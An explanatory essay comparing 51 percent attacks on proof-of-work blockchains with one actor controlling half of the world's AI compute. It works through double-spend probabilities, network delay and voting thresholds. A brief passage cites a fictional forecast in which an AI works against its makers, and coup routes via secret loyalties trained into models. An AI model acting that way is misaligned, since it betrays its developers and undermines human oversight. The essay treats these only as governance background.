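# Majority attacks on proof-of-work blockchains as an analogy for majority control of AI compute

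## How proof-of-work makes computing power count as votes

A blockchain is a public record of payments that many computers keep in common, without a bank or other central keeper. Bitcoin, the first and largest, runs on proof of work, in which computers earn the right to extend the record by using computing power to solve a puzzle. Anyone who controls more than half of the computing power behind such a blockchain can rewrite or censor its recent history, in what is known as a majority attack or 51 percent attack. A few firms and states own most of the chips that train and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and an actor who passes half of the world's AI computing capacity might become dangerous in the same way. Whether this comparison holds depends on why one half matters to a blockchain, which goes back to a problem with digital money.

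### The problem of spending a coin twice

A digital coin is information, so anyone can copy it. Satoshi Nakamoto's *Bitcoin* (2008) describes a coin as a chain of digital signatures. Each owner signs the coin over to the next, and the recipient can check all the earlier signatures. But the recipient cannot check whether the last owner had already signed the same coin over to someone else. The traditional solution is a mint, a central office that sees every payment and decides which of two conflicting ones came first. This works, but the whole currency then depends on the company that runs the mint.

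Nakamoto (a pseudonym; nobody has established whose) wanted recipients to be able to check, without relying on a mint, that the payer had not already spent the same money. To be sure that an earlier payment does not exist, a recipient has to know about all payments. So payers must announce every payment publicly, and everyone must agree on a single order. Agreement is the hard part because the participants are strangers who may lie. They could vote on the order, but counting one vote per internet address fails because one person can obtain thousands of addresses. Nakamoto chose to count computing power instead, which costs money and which nobody can gain by opening more accounts.

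### One block, from payment to acceptance

Suppose Alice pays Bob a dollar's worth of bitcoin. Her software broadcasts the payment to the network's nodes, the computers that check each payment against the rules. Some participants also mine, which means they gather new payments into a block, a page of the ledger, and compete to add it. In Nakamoto's paper, every node mines. Only miners have votes, and David Harding notes in *Bitcoin Paper Errata and Details* that the overwhelming majority of nodes today do not mine.

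To add a block, a miner must solve a puzzle that can only be solved by trial and error. The miner combines the payments, a fingerprint of the previous block and a number that the miner is free to choose. A hash function, a standard formula whose output looks random, turns this bundle into one large number. The block is valid if the result falls below a target. Otherwise, the miner changes the chosen number and tries again, an enormous number of times. Everybody else can check a winning answer with a single calculation. Because each block contains the fingerprint of the one before, changing an old payment invalidates the answers for that block and every block after it, so a forger has to solve all of those puzzles again.

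Every guess has the same tiny chance of success, whoever makes it. A miner's chance of finding the next block therefore equals its hashrate share, α, which is the fraction of the network's total hashrate (guesses per second) that the miner directs. Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes, or 144 a day, so a miner with α = 0.1 can expect to find about 14 a day. It may find none in a given morning, but over a month its share of blocks will be close to a tenth.

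The winner broadcasts the block. Nodes accept it only if every payment in it is valid and none reuses a spent coin. Miners show their acceptance by putting the block's fingerprint into the next block they attempt. The winner receives newly created coins and any fees.

Sometimes two miners find a block at nearly the same moment, and different parts of the network hear of different ones first. Each miner works on whichever block arrived first and keeps the other in reserve. When the next block extends one branch, everyone moves to that branch, because nodes follow the valid chain with the most work behind it. Nakamoto wrote of the "longest chain", and the first software did count blocks, but according to Harding, a change in July 2010 made it add up the work instead. The puzzle's difficulty varies over time, so counting blocks could let a long run of easy blocks beat a shorter run of hard ones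 that took more work.

A block that loses such a race becomes an orphan block, which is valid but outside the accepted chain and earns its miner nothing. *A Survey on Applications of Game Theory in Blockchain* (2019) points out that if most of the hashrate extends one branch, a miner who works on another produces only orphans, so self-interest leads the minority to switch to the majority's branch. This holds even when the majority is a cartel that has split off from the honest chain.

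Bob waits for his payment to gain confirmations. The block that holds the payment is the first confirmation, and each block on top adds another. He waits because of the risk of a reorganisation, in which the network switches from one recent run of blocks to a competing one with more work behind it. Short reorganisations happen by accident, in ties like the one above, but a long one may well be an attack. *Payment Does Not Imply Consensus (For Distributed Payment Systems)* (2021) works through the textbook case. Alice pays Bob in block E1, and Bob hands over the goods after several more blocks are added on top. Alice then goes back to E0, the block before the payment, and builds a rival to E1 that leaves the payment out. If she directs more than half of the hashrate, her branch will eventually overtake the public one, nodes will switch to it as the rule requires, and she can spend the coins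 again, which is called a double spend.

When miners buy faster machines and blocks start arriving too quickly, the software makes the puzzle harder to restore the intended pace. Bitcoin adjusts the difficulty every 2,016 blocks, which takes two weeks at that pace. According to Harding, a single adjustment can at most quadruple the rate of block production or cut it to a quarter. If every miner doubles their hashrate, the puzzle becomes twice as hard and each miner finds blocks at the same rate as before. Miners therefore gain influence over a blockchain only by increasing their computing power relative to other miners.

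### One-CPU-one-vote and the honest majority

Nakamoto described the scheme as "one-CPU-one-vote". A processor votes for a version of history by working on it, and the accumulated work is the vote count. Harding stresses that miners vote on the order of payments but not on the rules. Nodes reject a block that creates coins from nothing, however much work stands behind it. Miners also don't have equal votes. Most have long since replaced ordinary processors with chips that do little except solve this puzzle, and whoever buys more of these chips has more votes.

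Proof-of-work depends on the assumption, which Nakamoto repeats several times, that honest nodes together control more computing power than any cooperating group of attackers. If they do, the honest chain grows fastest, and an attacker who falls behind becomes less and less likely to catch up. Nothing in the protocol makes the assumption true. Nobody can tell beforehand which miners are honest because, in the words of the closing dialogue of *Better Safe than Sorry* (2023), "the honest parties cannot tell each other apart". Nakamoto argued instead that a greedy attacker with more power than everybody else ought to earn more by collecting new coins than by cheating, which would undermine the value of his own wealth.

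Harding would drop the word "majority" and have honest miners worry about attackers with about 30 percent of the hashrate, because a miner of that size can make others' work less profitable by withholding blocks (selfish mining). *On The Longest Chain Rule and Programmed Self-Destruction of Crypto Currencies* (2014), by Nicolas Courtois, argues that honest miners may control most of the hashrate without controlling it exclusively, since owners can move machines from one currency to another almost at once. Because the total hashrate isn't fixed, Courtois estimated that an attacker's hashrate could briefly be on the order of 500 percent in relative terms. Neither Harding nor Courtois disputes what a majority can do.

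### Half of the world's AI compute

The claim about AI is that an actor with a fifth or a third of the world's AI computing capacity is a strong competitor, but rivals, customers and governments can still hold it back. On this view, an actor with more than half, a compute majority, has a dangerous kind of power beyond ordinary market strength, because it has more capacity than everyone else combined.

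As of December 2026, nobody appears to have defended in print the idea that half of AI compute is a critical threshold, with or without the blockchain comparison. *AI 2027*, a forecast in story form that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, comes close. In it, the White House draws up a contingency plan to seize the datacenters of trailing American companies and give them to the leader, a fictional company called OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20 to 50 percent, against 10 percent for its Chinese rival. But the officials want to protect a lead over China, and they do not treat half as a threshold. A month later, OpenBrain's newest AI is already working against its makers, and the company did not need a majority of compute to build it.

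*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes another fictional scenario, in which a merger would put 60 percent of the compute for American AI systems under one company. The president proposes to block the merger, but the proposal dies after AI-generated economic models warn of collapse. By then, power has already shifted through control of the advice that officials receive. The profile also describes routes to an AI-enabled coup: military systems loyal to one official, secret loyalties that a developer trains into its models, and mass hacking. None of these obviously requires a majority of the world's chips.

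Compute share is also absent from the most careful definition available, in Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. The definition has three conditions: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, they use it to disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest it. The only majority in the definition is the people who are disempowered. Unequal access to hardware is one route to the first condition, and Stead and Hobbs note that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of global AI compute.

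Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain Ethereum and also writes about AI risk, would be the natural person to compare majority control of a blockchain with majority control of AI compute. Ethereum weighs votes by stake, the coins that participants deposit. According to CryptoNewz, Buterin discusses Lido, a service with roughly 24 percent of that stake, in a December 2025 essay. He thinks people fear Lido less than they would a single owner of that size because several dozen operators run it, but he adds that the community still watches to make sure it does not control a majority. On AI, he told 80,000 Hours that if every system grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay constant, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. The danger he describes there is a growing lead, which does not require a majority at any point. He does not seem to have connected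 the two ideas. *AI, Crypto, and the Arms Race for Superintelligence*, an essay from the blockchain company Nockchain, directly contrasts Bitcoin's proof of work with centralised AI, but it likens a lone superintelligence to a lone nuclear power.

AI compute is usually compared to nuclear material. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has an appendix on compute and uranium. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, on the grounds that compute determines an AI's capabilities much as the quantity of fissile material influences a weapon's yield. The uranium comparison concerns absolute amounts, since a state with enough uranium for a bomb has enough regardless of how much its neighbours hold. A hashrate majority, however, depends on how much computing power everyone else has. Anyone who sets a threshold at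 half of world compute is therefore using the blockchain analogy, even if unintentionally.

*SEDULity* (2025) describes a blockchain whose miners train machine-learning models instead of solving the usual puzzle, so AI computation literally counts as votes. Its security model assumes an adversary with less than half of the computing power. That threshold covers only the power on one ledger, so it is no guide to what half of the world's chips could be used to do elsewhere.

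### The argument in premises

Set out in full, the argument would have to go something like this:

1. On a proof-of-work blockchain, computing power settles which history stands, and each side's prospects depend on its share.
2. An actor with more than half therefore prevails in the end against all the others combined, while an actor with less cannot count on it.
3. AI compute likewise turns into the ability to get one's way, in markets, politics or war.
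4. The contests that would make an owner of AI compute dangerous have the same shape as the contest on a blockchain: one actor against all the rest together, with the larger total winning.
5. So an actor becomes dangerous on passing half of the world's AI compute.
6. So that is the line for governments to guard.

The first two premises are Nakamoto's and are well supported. *Mitigating 51% Attacks in Blockchain Systems Through Early Detection and Checkpoint-Based Defense* (2026) cautions that reaching 50 percent doesn't guarantee a successful attack, since the attacker must also sustain the advantage for long enough. Premise 3 has some support. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites a correlation of over 95 percent between the compute behind a model and its performance on standard benchmarks, although benchmarks don't directly measure power over other people.

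The argument depends most on premise 4, which has the least support. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came close to asserting it in 2024, when he argued, as TIME reported, that if everyone has similar models, institutions with more compute can keep bad actors with less in check. This is effectively an honest-majority assumption, and Hamza Tariq Chaudhry, a policy specialist, replied that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent". By August 2026, Zuckerberg was himself presenting the wide distribution of superintelligence as a safeguard against concentrated power, in a letter that Fox Business covered in *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*.

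Step 5 also doesn't specify who counts as an actor. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, estimates that the United States has 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China 15 percent, so if the actors are countries, one already has a majority. No specialist AI developer is close to one. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million worldwide (one H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip).

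Even if all of that could be repaired, step 6 would not follow from step 5 without a further assumption about where harm begins. A threshold is sharp if the outcome changes abruptly there, and misplaced if the harm in question begins at some other value. Suppose a town has a four-metre flood wall. The high street is dry when the river is at 3.9 metres and under water when it is at 4.1, so four metres is a sharp threshold for the street. But groundwater starts to rise into the cellars when the river reaches three metres. If the flood siren sounds at four metres, its threshold is right for the street but misplaced for the cellars, and measuring the wall more exactly will not fix that.

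*Mitigating 51% Attacks in Blockchain Systems Through Early Detection and Checkpoint-Based Defense* keeps 50 percent as the critical threshold but sets its early warning at 45 percent, which leaves time to intervene against a majority attack while the attacker is still gathering hashrate. Harding's 30 percent threshold marks a different harm, which is already under way by the time an alarm at 45 percent goes off.

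## Why one half is the tipping point in a race between two chains

An attacker with more than half of a blockchain's hashrate adds blocks faster, on average, than everyone else combined, so the attacker's branch eventually gets ahead. With less than half, the attacker falls further behind on average and needs luck to catch up. Nakamoto calculated the chance of catching up by treating the race as a gambler's ruin problem, in which a player bets repeatedly at fixed odds and tries to get back to even.

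### One block, one step

Alice has paid Bob and is secretly building a branch that leaves the payment out. Let z be the number of blocks by which her branch trails the public one. It goes up by one when an honest miner finds a block and down by one when Alice does. Alice finds the next block with probability α and an honest miner finds it with probability 1 − α, regardless of who found the earlier blocks, so z follows a random walk. Alice wins if z ever reaches −1, because her branch is then one block longer than the public one and the nodes switch to it.

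*Analysis of hashrate-based double-spending* (Rosenfeld, 2012) describes the random walk under the simplifying assumptions that both sides keep a constant hashrate and the difficulty does not change. Whether Alice ever wins then depends only on the order in which the two sides find their blocks, not on the time between blocks.

Let r be the probability that Alice ever improves her position by one block, starting from wherever she is now. With probability α she finds the next block and has managed it at once. With probability 1 − α the honest miners find it, and she has to improve by one block twice over, which has probability r × r. Therefore:

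r = α + (1 − α)r²

Two values of r satisfy this equation, 1 and α/(1 − α). If α is below one half, the honest branch grows faster on average and Alice may never gain her block, so r is the smaller value, α/(1 − α). If α is one half or more, α/(1 − α) is at least 1, and since a probability cannot exceed 1, r is 1.

To get ahead from z blocks behind, Alice has to improve by one block z + 1 times over. Her chance of ever overtaking is therefore:

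- (α/(1 − α))^(z+1) if α is below one half
- 1 if α is one half or more

Nakamoto's formula has z in the exponent instead of z + 1 because it gives the chance of drawing level. Both versions assume that Alice never gives up. *An Explanation of Nakamoto's Analysis of Double-spend Attacks* (2017) calls the model a little strange because the attacker has an infinite budget for playing on but only limited computing power. At exactly one half, Alice is certain to get ahead eventually only because she never gives up, and her average wait is infinite.

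### Six blocks behind and a hundred blocks behind

Suppose Alice is six blocks behind, so the exponent is seven. With 40 percent of the hashrate, her chance of ever overtaking is (0.40/0.60)^7, or about 6 percent. Her chance rises to 25 percent with 45 percent of the hashrate and to 76 percent with 49 percent. At 51 percent she is certain to succeed.

These numbers rise steadily, with no jump at one half. As α approaches one half from below, α/(1 − α) approaches 1, and so does any fixed power of it. Six blocks from the tip of the chain, the attacker's chance is already high before α reaches one half, where it becomes 100 percent.

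A minority attacker is much less likely to make up a larger deficit, because the same ratio is multiplied by itself many more times. On Bitcoin, 100 blocks take about 17 hours and 1,000 blocks about a week.

| Alice's share (α) | Chance from 6 blocks behind | From 100 blocks behind | From 1,000 blocks behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 45% | 25% | 2 in a billion | practically 0 |
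| 49% | 76% | 1.8% | practically 0 |
| 49.9% | 97% | 67% | 1.8% |
| 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If Alice starts 100 blocks behind, raising her share of the hashrate from 49 to 51 percent turns almost certain failure into certain success. This threshold gets sharper the further behind she starts. To have a one-in-twenty chance of ever overtaking, she needs 39.5 percent of the hashrate from six blocks behind, 49.3 percent from 100 and 49.93 percent from 1,000. The width of the range in which the outcome is in doubt is roughly inversely proportional to the number of blocks she has to make up.

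The 50 percent threshold is sharp for blocks deep in the chain. For the last few blocks, which shops and exchanges check before handing over goods, an attacker's chance of success rises gradually with its share of computing power and reaches certainty at 50 percent.

### The waiting time above one half

With a majority, Alice is certain to overtake the other chain eventually, but if her majority is narrow, it can take weeks. With a share of α, she gains an average of α − (1 − α) blocks, or 2α − 1, for each block found by either side. At 51 percent, that is a fiftieth of a block. To overtake from six blocks behind, she needs a net gain of seven, which takes 350 blocks on average, or about 2.4 days if the two sides together find a block every ten minutes. At 60 percent, she gains a fifth of a block and needs 35 blocks on average, which takes a little under six hours. From 100 blocks behind,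 the averages are 5,050 blocks (five weeks) at 51 percent and 505 blocks (three and a half days) at 60 percent. The five-week figure is rough because the difficulty can adjust in that time.

The length of an attack also varies widely around the average of 350 blocks. About four in five attacks at 51 percent finish sooner, while a few last for weeks and raise the average.

Over any limited period, the difference between 49 and 51 percent of the hashrate is modest. Every run of blocks that takes Alice from six behind to one ahead contains exactly seven more of her blocks than of the honest miners'. The probability of each such run at 49 percent is therefore (49/51)^7, or about 0.76, times its probability at 51 percent. The same ratio applies to her chance of overtaking by any given deadline. Within 350 blocks, she succeeds about 80 percent of the time with 51 percent of the hashrate and about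 60 percent of the time with 49 percent.

Rosenfeld acknowledges that an attacker with a majority of the hashrate can still fail if they cannot keep it long enough, but he doubts that anyone would assemble that much and hold it so briefly. His doubt was reasonable in 2012, though it is less so if, as Courtois argued in 2014, owners can move machines between currencies almost instantly.

### How long Bob should wait

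Bob's problem differs from the one in the table because Alice's branch is secret, so he does not know how far behind she is. While his payment collects confirmations, she is mining too. If she has 40 percent of the hashrate, she will on average have found four blocks by the time the honest miners have found six. Bob's six confirmations may therefore correspond to a lead of only two blocks.

Nakamoto first estimated how many blocks Alice has found while Bob waits for z blocks, using a Poisson distribution (the standard formula for counting random events over a fixed time) with an average of zα/(1 − α). Nakamoto then multiplied the probability of each possible number by her chance of making up the remaining deficit, and added up the results. For an attacker with 10 percent of the hashrate, the attack's chance of success falls from 20 percent at z = 1 to 0.09 percent at z = 5.

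The Poisson step is slightly wrong because it assumes that the honest miners take exactly the average time to find their blocks. Sometimes they are slow, which gives Alice extra time, and she gains more from this than she loses when they are fast. Rosenfeld replaced the Poisson distribution with the negative binomial, which counts how many blocks Alice finds before the honest miners find their nth, however long that takes. Rosenfeld also requires her to get ahead instead of drawing level, but lets her start with one block already mined, and these two changes cancel out.

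Grunspan and Pérez-Marco reached the same corrected probabilities in *Double spend races* (2017) and compared them with Nakamoto's. The table shows how many confirmations Bob needs to keep Alice's chance of a double spend below 0.1 percent.

| Alice's share (α) | Nakamoto | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 6 |
| 15% | 8 | 9 |
| 20% | 11 | 13 |
| 25% | 15 | 20 |
| 30% | 24 | 32 |
| 35% | 41 | 58 |
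| 40% | 89 | 133 |
| 45% | 340 | 539 |

Nakamoto's figures here always understate the attacker's chance of success, and the relative error grows as Bob waits longer. Against a 30 percent attacker, Nakamoto's figure after ten blocks is 4.2 percent, while the correct one is 6.5 percent. After 50 blocks both are tiny, but the correct one is about 50 times as large. The correction doesn't change the tipping point, since both columns still rise without limit as α approaches one half.

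Grunspan and Pérez-Marco also proved what Nakamoto had only asserted, that the attacker's chance of success shrinks exponentially as confirmations accumulate. After many confirmations, each new one multiplies the chance by roughly 4α(1 − α), where α is the attacker's share of the computing power. For an attacker with 10 percent, this factor is 0.36, so each block removes almost two-thirds of the remaining risk. At 40 percent the factor is 0.96, and at 45 percent it is 0.99, so each block removes only 1 percent of the remaining risk. At one half the factor is 1, so waiting for more confirmations does not reduce the risk.

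Many recipients of bitcoin wait for six confirmations. Rosenfeld calculates that an attacker's chance of reversing a payment after six confirmations is 0.06 percent with 10 percent of the hashrate, 2.3 percent with 20 percent, 16 percent with 30 percent, 49 percent with 40 percent and 89 percent with 48 percent. According to Rosenfeld, the number six rests on two arbitrary choices: that nobody is likely to gather more than 10 percent of the hashrate, and that a risk below 0.1 percent is negligible. Waiting for six confirmations therefore protects against a small attacker, but an attacker with 40 percent of the hashrate, still well short of a majority, succeeds about half the time.

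Bob can estimate his risk a little better if he also considers how long the confirmations took. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco calculated the risk with this information included. Six confirmations that arrive slowly are weaker evidence than six that arrive quickly, because Alice has had longer to mine in secret.

### Network delay moves the line

A new block takes some seconds to reach every honest miner, a delay we have ignored so far. If other honest miners find a rival block in that time, one of the two becomes an orphan. The honest side wastes some of its hashrate this way, but Alice doesn't, because she always knows about her own blocks.

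Two teams independently worked out how much this matters: Dembo, Tse and colleagues (2020), in *Everything is a Race and Nakamoto Always Wins*, and Gaži, Kiayias and Russell (2020), in *Tight Consistency Bounds for Bitcoin*. Let λ be the number of blocks per second that all miners find together, and Δ the longest time in seconds that a block needs to reach every honest miner. The blockchain is secure as long as:

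α < (1 − α)/(1 + (1 − α)λΔ)

The product λΔ is the average number of blocks that miners find during one delay. If it is zero, the condition reduces to α < 1 − α, which gives the usual threshold of one half.

In terms of time, the condition is that Alice must take longer, on average, to find a block than the honest chain takes to grow by one block in the worst case. That worst-case time is the time the honest miners need to find a block plus the delay Δ before they can all build on it. On Bitcoin, λ is one block per 600 seconds and Δ is around 10 seconds, so λΔ is about 1/60. The two times are equal, at about 1,205 seconds, when Alice has 49.8 percent of the hashrate. Delay therefore lowers Bitcoin's tipping point from 50 percent by about a fifth of a percentage point.

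The delay lowers the limit more on a faster blockchain. Suppose miners find a block every 10 seconds on average and the delay is also 10 seconds, so that λΔ is 1. An attacker with 38.2 percent of the hashrate finds a block every 26.2 seconds. The honest miners, with 61.8 percent, find one every 16.2 seconds, but the delay brings their time to 26.2 seconds as well. The limit is therefore 38.2 percent. Gaži and colleagues estimated that the proof-of-work blockchains of 2020 that aimed for high throughput, including Ethereum at the time, produced about one block per delay. Bitcoin's limit is close to one half because it produces blocks much more slowly.

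Both papers favor the attacker by assuming it can delay every honest block by the full Δ. Gaži and colleagues even let the attacker know in advance who will find each block and when, and the limit stays the same. On a real network, where most blocks travel faster than the worst case, an attacker would probably need somewhat more computing power than the formula requires.

The same two papers also showed that no cleverer attack can reverse old history from below the limit. Nakamoto had analysed only the private race, in which an attacker builds one secret branch and releases it at the end. An attacker could instead publish blocks at many different moments to keep the honest miners split between branches. Dembo and colleagues divided the resulting tree of blocks into pieces, each of which starts with an honest block and otherwise contains only the attacker's blocks. No piece can grow faster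 than the secret branch in the private race. If that branch is too slow to win, then from time to time an honest block appears that none of the attacker's earlier branches will ever overtake, and all the history before it becomes permanent. Selfish mining can still be profitable below the limit.

In *Rigorous and Generalized Proof of Security of Bitcoin Protocol*, Blake, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a mistake in this proof. Dembo and colleagues had treated the gap between the two chains as a random walk even with delay. Blake and colleagues give a counterexample, repair the argument and arrive at the same limit. Gaži and colleagues had already reached that limit by a different method, so the mistake gave little reason to doubt it.

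Even when an attacker is below the limit, a payment can take impractically long to become safe. In *Security, Latency, and Throughput of Proof-of-Work Nakamoto Consensus*, Cao and Guo (2023) calculated how many confirmations make a payment 99.9 percent safe on a network with Bitcoin's block rate and a 10-second delay. The number is between 6 and 8 against an attacker with 10 percent of the mining power, between 122 and 156 against one with 40 percent, and between 26,720 and 44,024 against one with 49.2 percent, which is still below the limit of 49.8 percent. At ten minutes a block, Bob would wait between six and ten months in the last case.

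A head start helps a small attacker more than network delay does. In *Refined Bitcoin Security-Latency Under Network Delay*, Doger and Ulukus (2022) calculate that an attacker with 10 percent of the hash power has between a 0.112 and 0.177 percent chance of reversing a payment with six confirmations, two to three times Rosenfeld's 0.059 percent. Their attacker mines in secret before the payment and may have a lead of several blocks by then, while Rosenfeld assumes a lead of only one. An earlier lower bound that allowed for a lead but ignored delay was already 0.106 percent.

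The tipping point also depends on the kind of lottery that decides who adds a block. Dembo and colleagues applied their method to Chia, a blockchain that follows the longest chain but awards blocks according to disk space instead of computing power. A Bitcoin miner's machine can work on only one branch at a time, but a Chia attacker can try to extend every block in the tree at once, with a separate chance to win on each. This lowers the tipping point to 1/(1 + e), where e is about 2.718, or about 27 percent, even with no delay.

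### Voting rules and the one-third limit

Other systems reach agreement by voting rather than by a race. Their members are known, and a decision stands once enough of them have voted for it. The critical share in these systems is usually one third.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which gave Byzantine agreement its name, shows how one traitor among three parties can prevent the other two from agreeing. A commander orders two lieutenants either to attack or to retreat, and one of the three may be a traitor. Loyal lieutenants must do the same thing, and they must obey the commander if the commander is loyal. Suppose the first lieutenant receives an order to attack, but the second reports an order to retreat. The first cannot tell whether the second is lying or the commander sent different orders, and so must attack in case the commander is loyal. By the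 same reasoning, the second lieutenant must follow an order to retreat. If the commander is the traitor and sends each a different order, the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

The same limit applies to larger armies. If 3m generals could cope with m traitors, three generals could cope with one by each acting as a third of the larger army, which is impossible. Coping with m traitors therefore takes at least 3m + 1 generals, so fewer than a third can be traitors. But this holds only for oral messages, which a traitor can misreport. If the generals sign their orders and nobody can forge a signature, a lieutenant can show the others exactly what the commander wrote. Lamport and colleagues proved that the loyal generals can then agree however many traitors there are.

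Many modern voting systems use signatures but still have a limit of one third on the attacker's share of votes, because messages can arrive late and members cannot wait for everyone. Suppose a decision needs a fraction Q of all votes. An attacker with more than 1 − Q can block every decision by not voting. Two contradictory decisions need 2Q votes in total. Honest members vote only once, so the attacker must control at least 2Q − 1 of the votes and cast them twice. Raising Q makes contradictory decisions harder but blocking easier. The two limits are equal when 1 − Q = 2Q − 1, which gives Q = 2/3 and a limit of one third for both.

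Ethereum makes blocks final with a two-thirds majority of the stake. *Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense*, a guide on the project's website, lists what an attacker gains at each level:

- With a third of the stake, the attacker can stop blocks from becoming final, though the protocol gradually drains the stake of members who do not vote until the rest make up two-thirds again.
- With 34 percent, the attacker can in theory make two conflicting branches final. If the honest members split evenly, each branch gets 33 percent from them and 34 from the attacker, which makes 67. The attacker would lose the entire stake as a penalty for voting twice.
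- With more than half, the attacker decides which branch the others follow and can censor payments.
- With two-thirds, the attacker can also rewrite blocks that were already final.

One half is on this list, but an attacker can do damage in two other ways before reaching it. Each harm has its own threshold, determined by how many votes the rule requires for that step.

Designers can also change the one-third limit. According to zkSecurity's *Optimistic One-Vote-Round Finality in BFT Consensus*, most blockchains of this kind need two rounds of voting to reach a final decision and tolerate up to a third of malicious members. Several newer designs are faster because they need only one round, but they tolerate only 20 percent. Solana, a large blockchain that also counts votes by stake, switched to such a design on 21 October 2026 through a software change that didn't require anyone to buy or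 sell coins. According to Solana Foundation's *Alpenglow* (2026), the new design tolerates 20 percent malicious stake plus another 20 percent offline, and aims to reach a final decision in about 150 milliseconds, down from 12.8 seconds.

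## What a hashrate majority can and cannot do

A miner with more than half of the hashrate can eventually make its own branch beat any other valid one, and all of a majority's powers come from this. But it cannot make nodes accept an invalid branch, because each node checks every block against the rules before counting its work.

### Reversing, censoring and taking every reward

An attacker can double-spend only their own payments. Suppose Alice's secret branch leaves out both her payment to Bob and a payment from Carol to Dave in the same block. Carol's signed payment is still valid, so any miner can put it in a later block. Only Carol can sign a conflicting payment, and Dave loses his money only if she does. Alice therefore needs a victim who deals with her directly and cannot recover what he hands over, such as an exchange. The miners of the blocks she replaces also lose their rewards.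 Bitcoin makes miners wait about 100 blocks before they spend a reward, so a shorter reorganisation does not undo payments made with those rewards.

Any miner can leave a payment out of its own blocks. If a miner with 30 percent of the hashrate does this, the payment goes into another miner's block after about 14 minutes on average instead of ten. A majority can also refuse to build on any block that contains the payment. Its own branch then overtakes that block, which becomes an orphan. The other miners soon learn that including the payment costs them a block reward, worth about $200,000 at the August 2026 price. Once they all expect this, they leave the payment out too, and the majority hardly needs to orphan any blocks.

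A majority can also ignore everyone else's blocks, whatever they contain. A miner with 51 percent of Bitcoin's hashrate finds about 73 of the 144 blocks each day. At 3.125 new bitcoin per block, it earns about 230 bitcoin a day, excluding fees. If it builds only on its own blocks, all the others' blocks eventually become orphans. The miner earns no more at first, because it still finds 73 blocks a day. But the accepted chain now grows at half its normal pace, so 2,016 blocks take about 27 days instead of 14, and the difficulty adjustment then makes the puzzle about half as hard. The miner then finds 144 blocks a day and earns 450 bitcoin, almost double, with the same machines.

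These powers last only as long as the majority does. Once the attacker's share falls well below half, other miners can include the censored payment and collect rewards again. But a completed double spend stays in place because honest miners build on the attacker's branch once it has the most work.

### Why nodes check validity before work

Suppose Alice has 90 percent of the hashrate and mines a block that moves Carol's coins to herself. She does not have Carol's signature, so every node that checks the block rejects it. Even if Alice adds a thousand more blocks on top, nodes will reject those too, because they build on an invalid block.

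The same check stops her from creating money. *Block Chain*, a chapter of Bitcoin's developer guide, explains that nodes reject a payment that pays out more than it takes in. The one exception is the payment that gives a miner its reward, which the software limits to a scheduled amount plus fees. If the schedule allows 3.125 bitcoin, fees come to less than 0.875, and Alice awards herself four, nodes reject her block and the electricity she used to mine it is wasted. Half of the hashrate is a threshold for control over the order of payments, but even 100 percent does not let a miner steal coins or create extra ones.

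This protection covers only people whose software does the checking. Nakamoto's paper also describes a light wallet, which downloads a short summary of each block and trusts the branch with the most work. Nakamoto warned that an attacker could fool such a wallet with invented payments for as long as they held a majority.

A majority can, however, make the rules stricter. Suppose miners with 60 percent of the hashrate decide to halve the maximum block size. Every node accepts their smaller blocks, because these are also valid under the old rules, and the majority can orphan any larger block. Developers call this a soft fork, and it amounts to censoring a whole class of blocks. Doubling the limit would be a hard fork, which makes previously invalid blocks valid. Nodes that keep the old rules reject the larger blocks no matter how much work is behind them, so the miners need users to change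 their software.

### The block-size dispute of 2017

Bitcoin's users tested both kinds of change in 2017. Blocks were full, and one camp wanted larger ones to make payments cheaper. The other camp feared that larger blocks would make running a node too expensive for ordinary people, and preferred SegWit, a soft fork that made room for more payments without breaking the old limit.

Miners were slow to adopt SegWit, so some users planned to force it. Under Bitcoin Improvement Proposal 148 (BIP-148), their nodes would reject any block after 1 August 2017 that did not signal support for SegWit. In July, miners with more than 80 percent of the hashrate adopted a similar rule, BIP-91, and began to reject blocks that didn't signal. The August deadline passed without a split, and SegWit activated later that month.

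Companies that directed more than 80 percent of the hashrate had also agreed to follow SegWit with a hard fork that doubled the block size. Many users and developers refused to adopt the fork, and in November the organisers cancelled it for lack of consensus. The large majority of miners that had been enough to tighten the rules with SegWit was not enough to loosen them with a bigger block size.

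Some supporters of larger blocks had already left by then to start Bitcoin Cash on 1 August. It shares Bitcoin's history up to that day but allows blocks of eight megabytes. Graf, in *Why can't I see that Bitcoin Cash is a scam?*, called it Bitcoin's "first speciation event", because both chains have an unbroken line of blocks back to the same first block. Everyone who held bitcoin at the split received the same number of coins on the new chain. Bitcoin Cash had far less hashrate, so its developers added a rule that made the mining puzzle easier whenever blocks came too slowly.

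Bitcoin Cash survived but never displaced Bitcoin. Jameson Lopp, co-founder of Casa, which helps customers store bitcoin securely, attributes this to economic weight. In *BIP-110 Post Mortem*, he writes that Bitcoin Cash's billionaire backers, including Jihan Wu, whose company was the largest maker of mining machines, could not persuade exchanges and users to follow them.

### BIP-110 and the split of August 2026

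BIP-110 was an attempt to limit, for about a year, the images and other files that people can store on Bitcoin. Since 2023, users have paid miners to put such files into blocks. Node operators have to download and store them, although only the miners receive the fees. Dathon Ohm wrote the proposal, which credits an original draft by Luke Dashjr. Dashjr maintains Bitcoin Knots, an alternative to the standard node software, and was then chief technology officer of Ocean, a small mining pool (an organisation that directs the combined hashrate of many machine owners).

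Critics doubted that the limits would work. According to Lopp, within three hours of the proposal's publication the developer Peter Todd had stored its full text in a payment that complied with the proposed rules.

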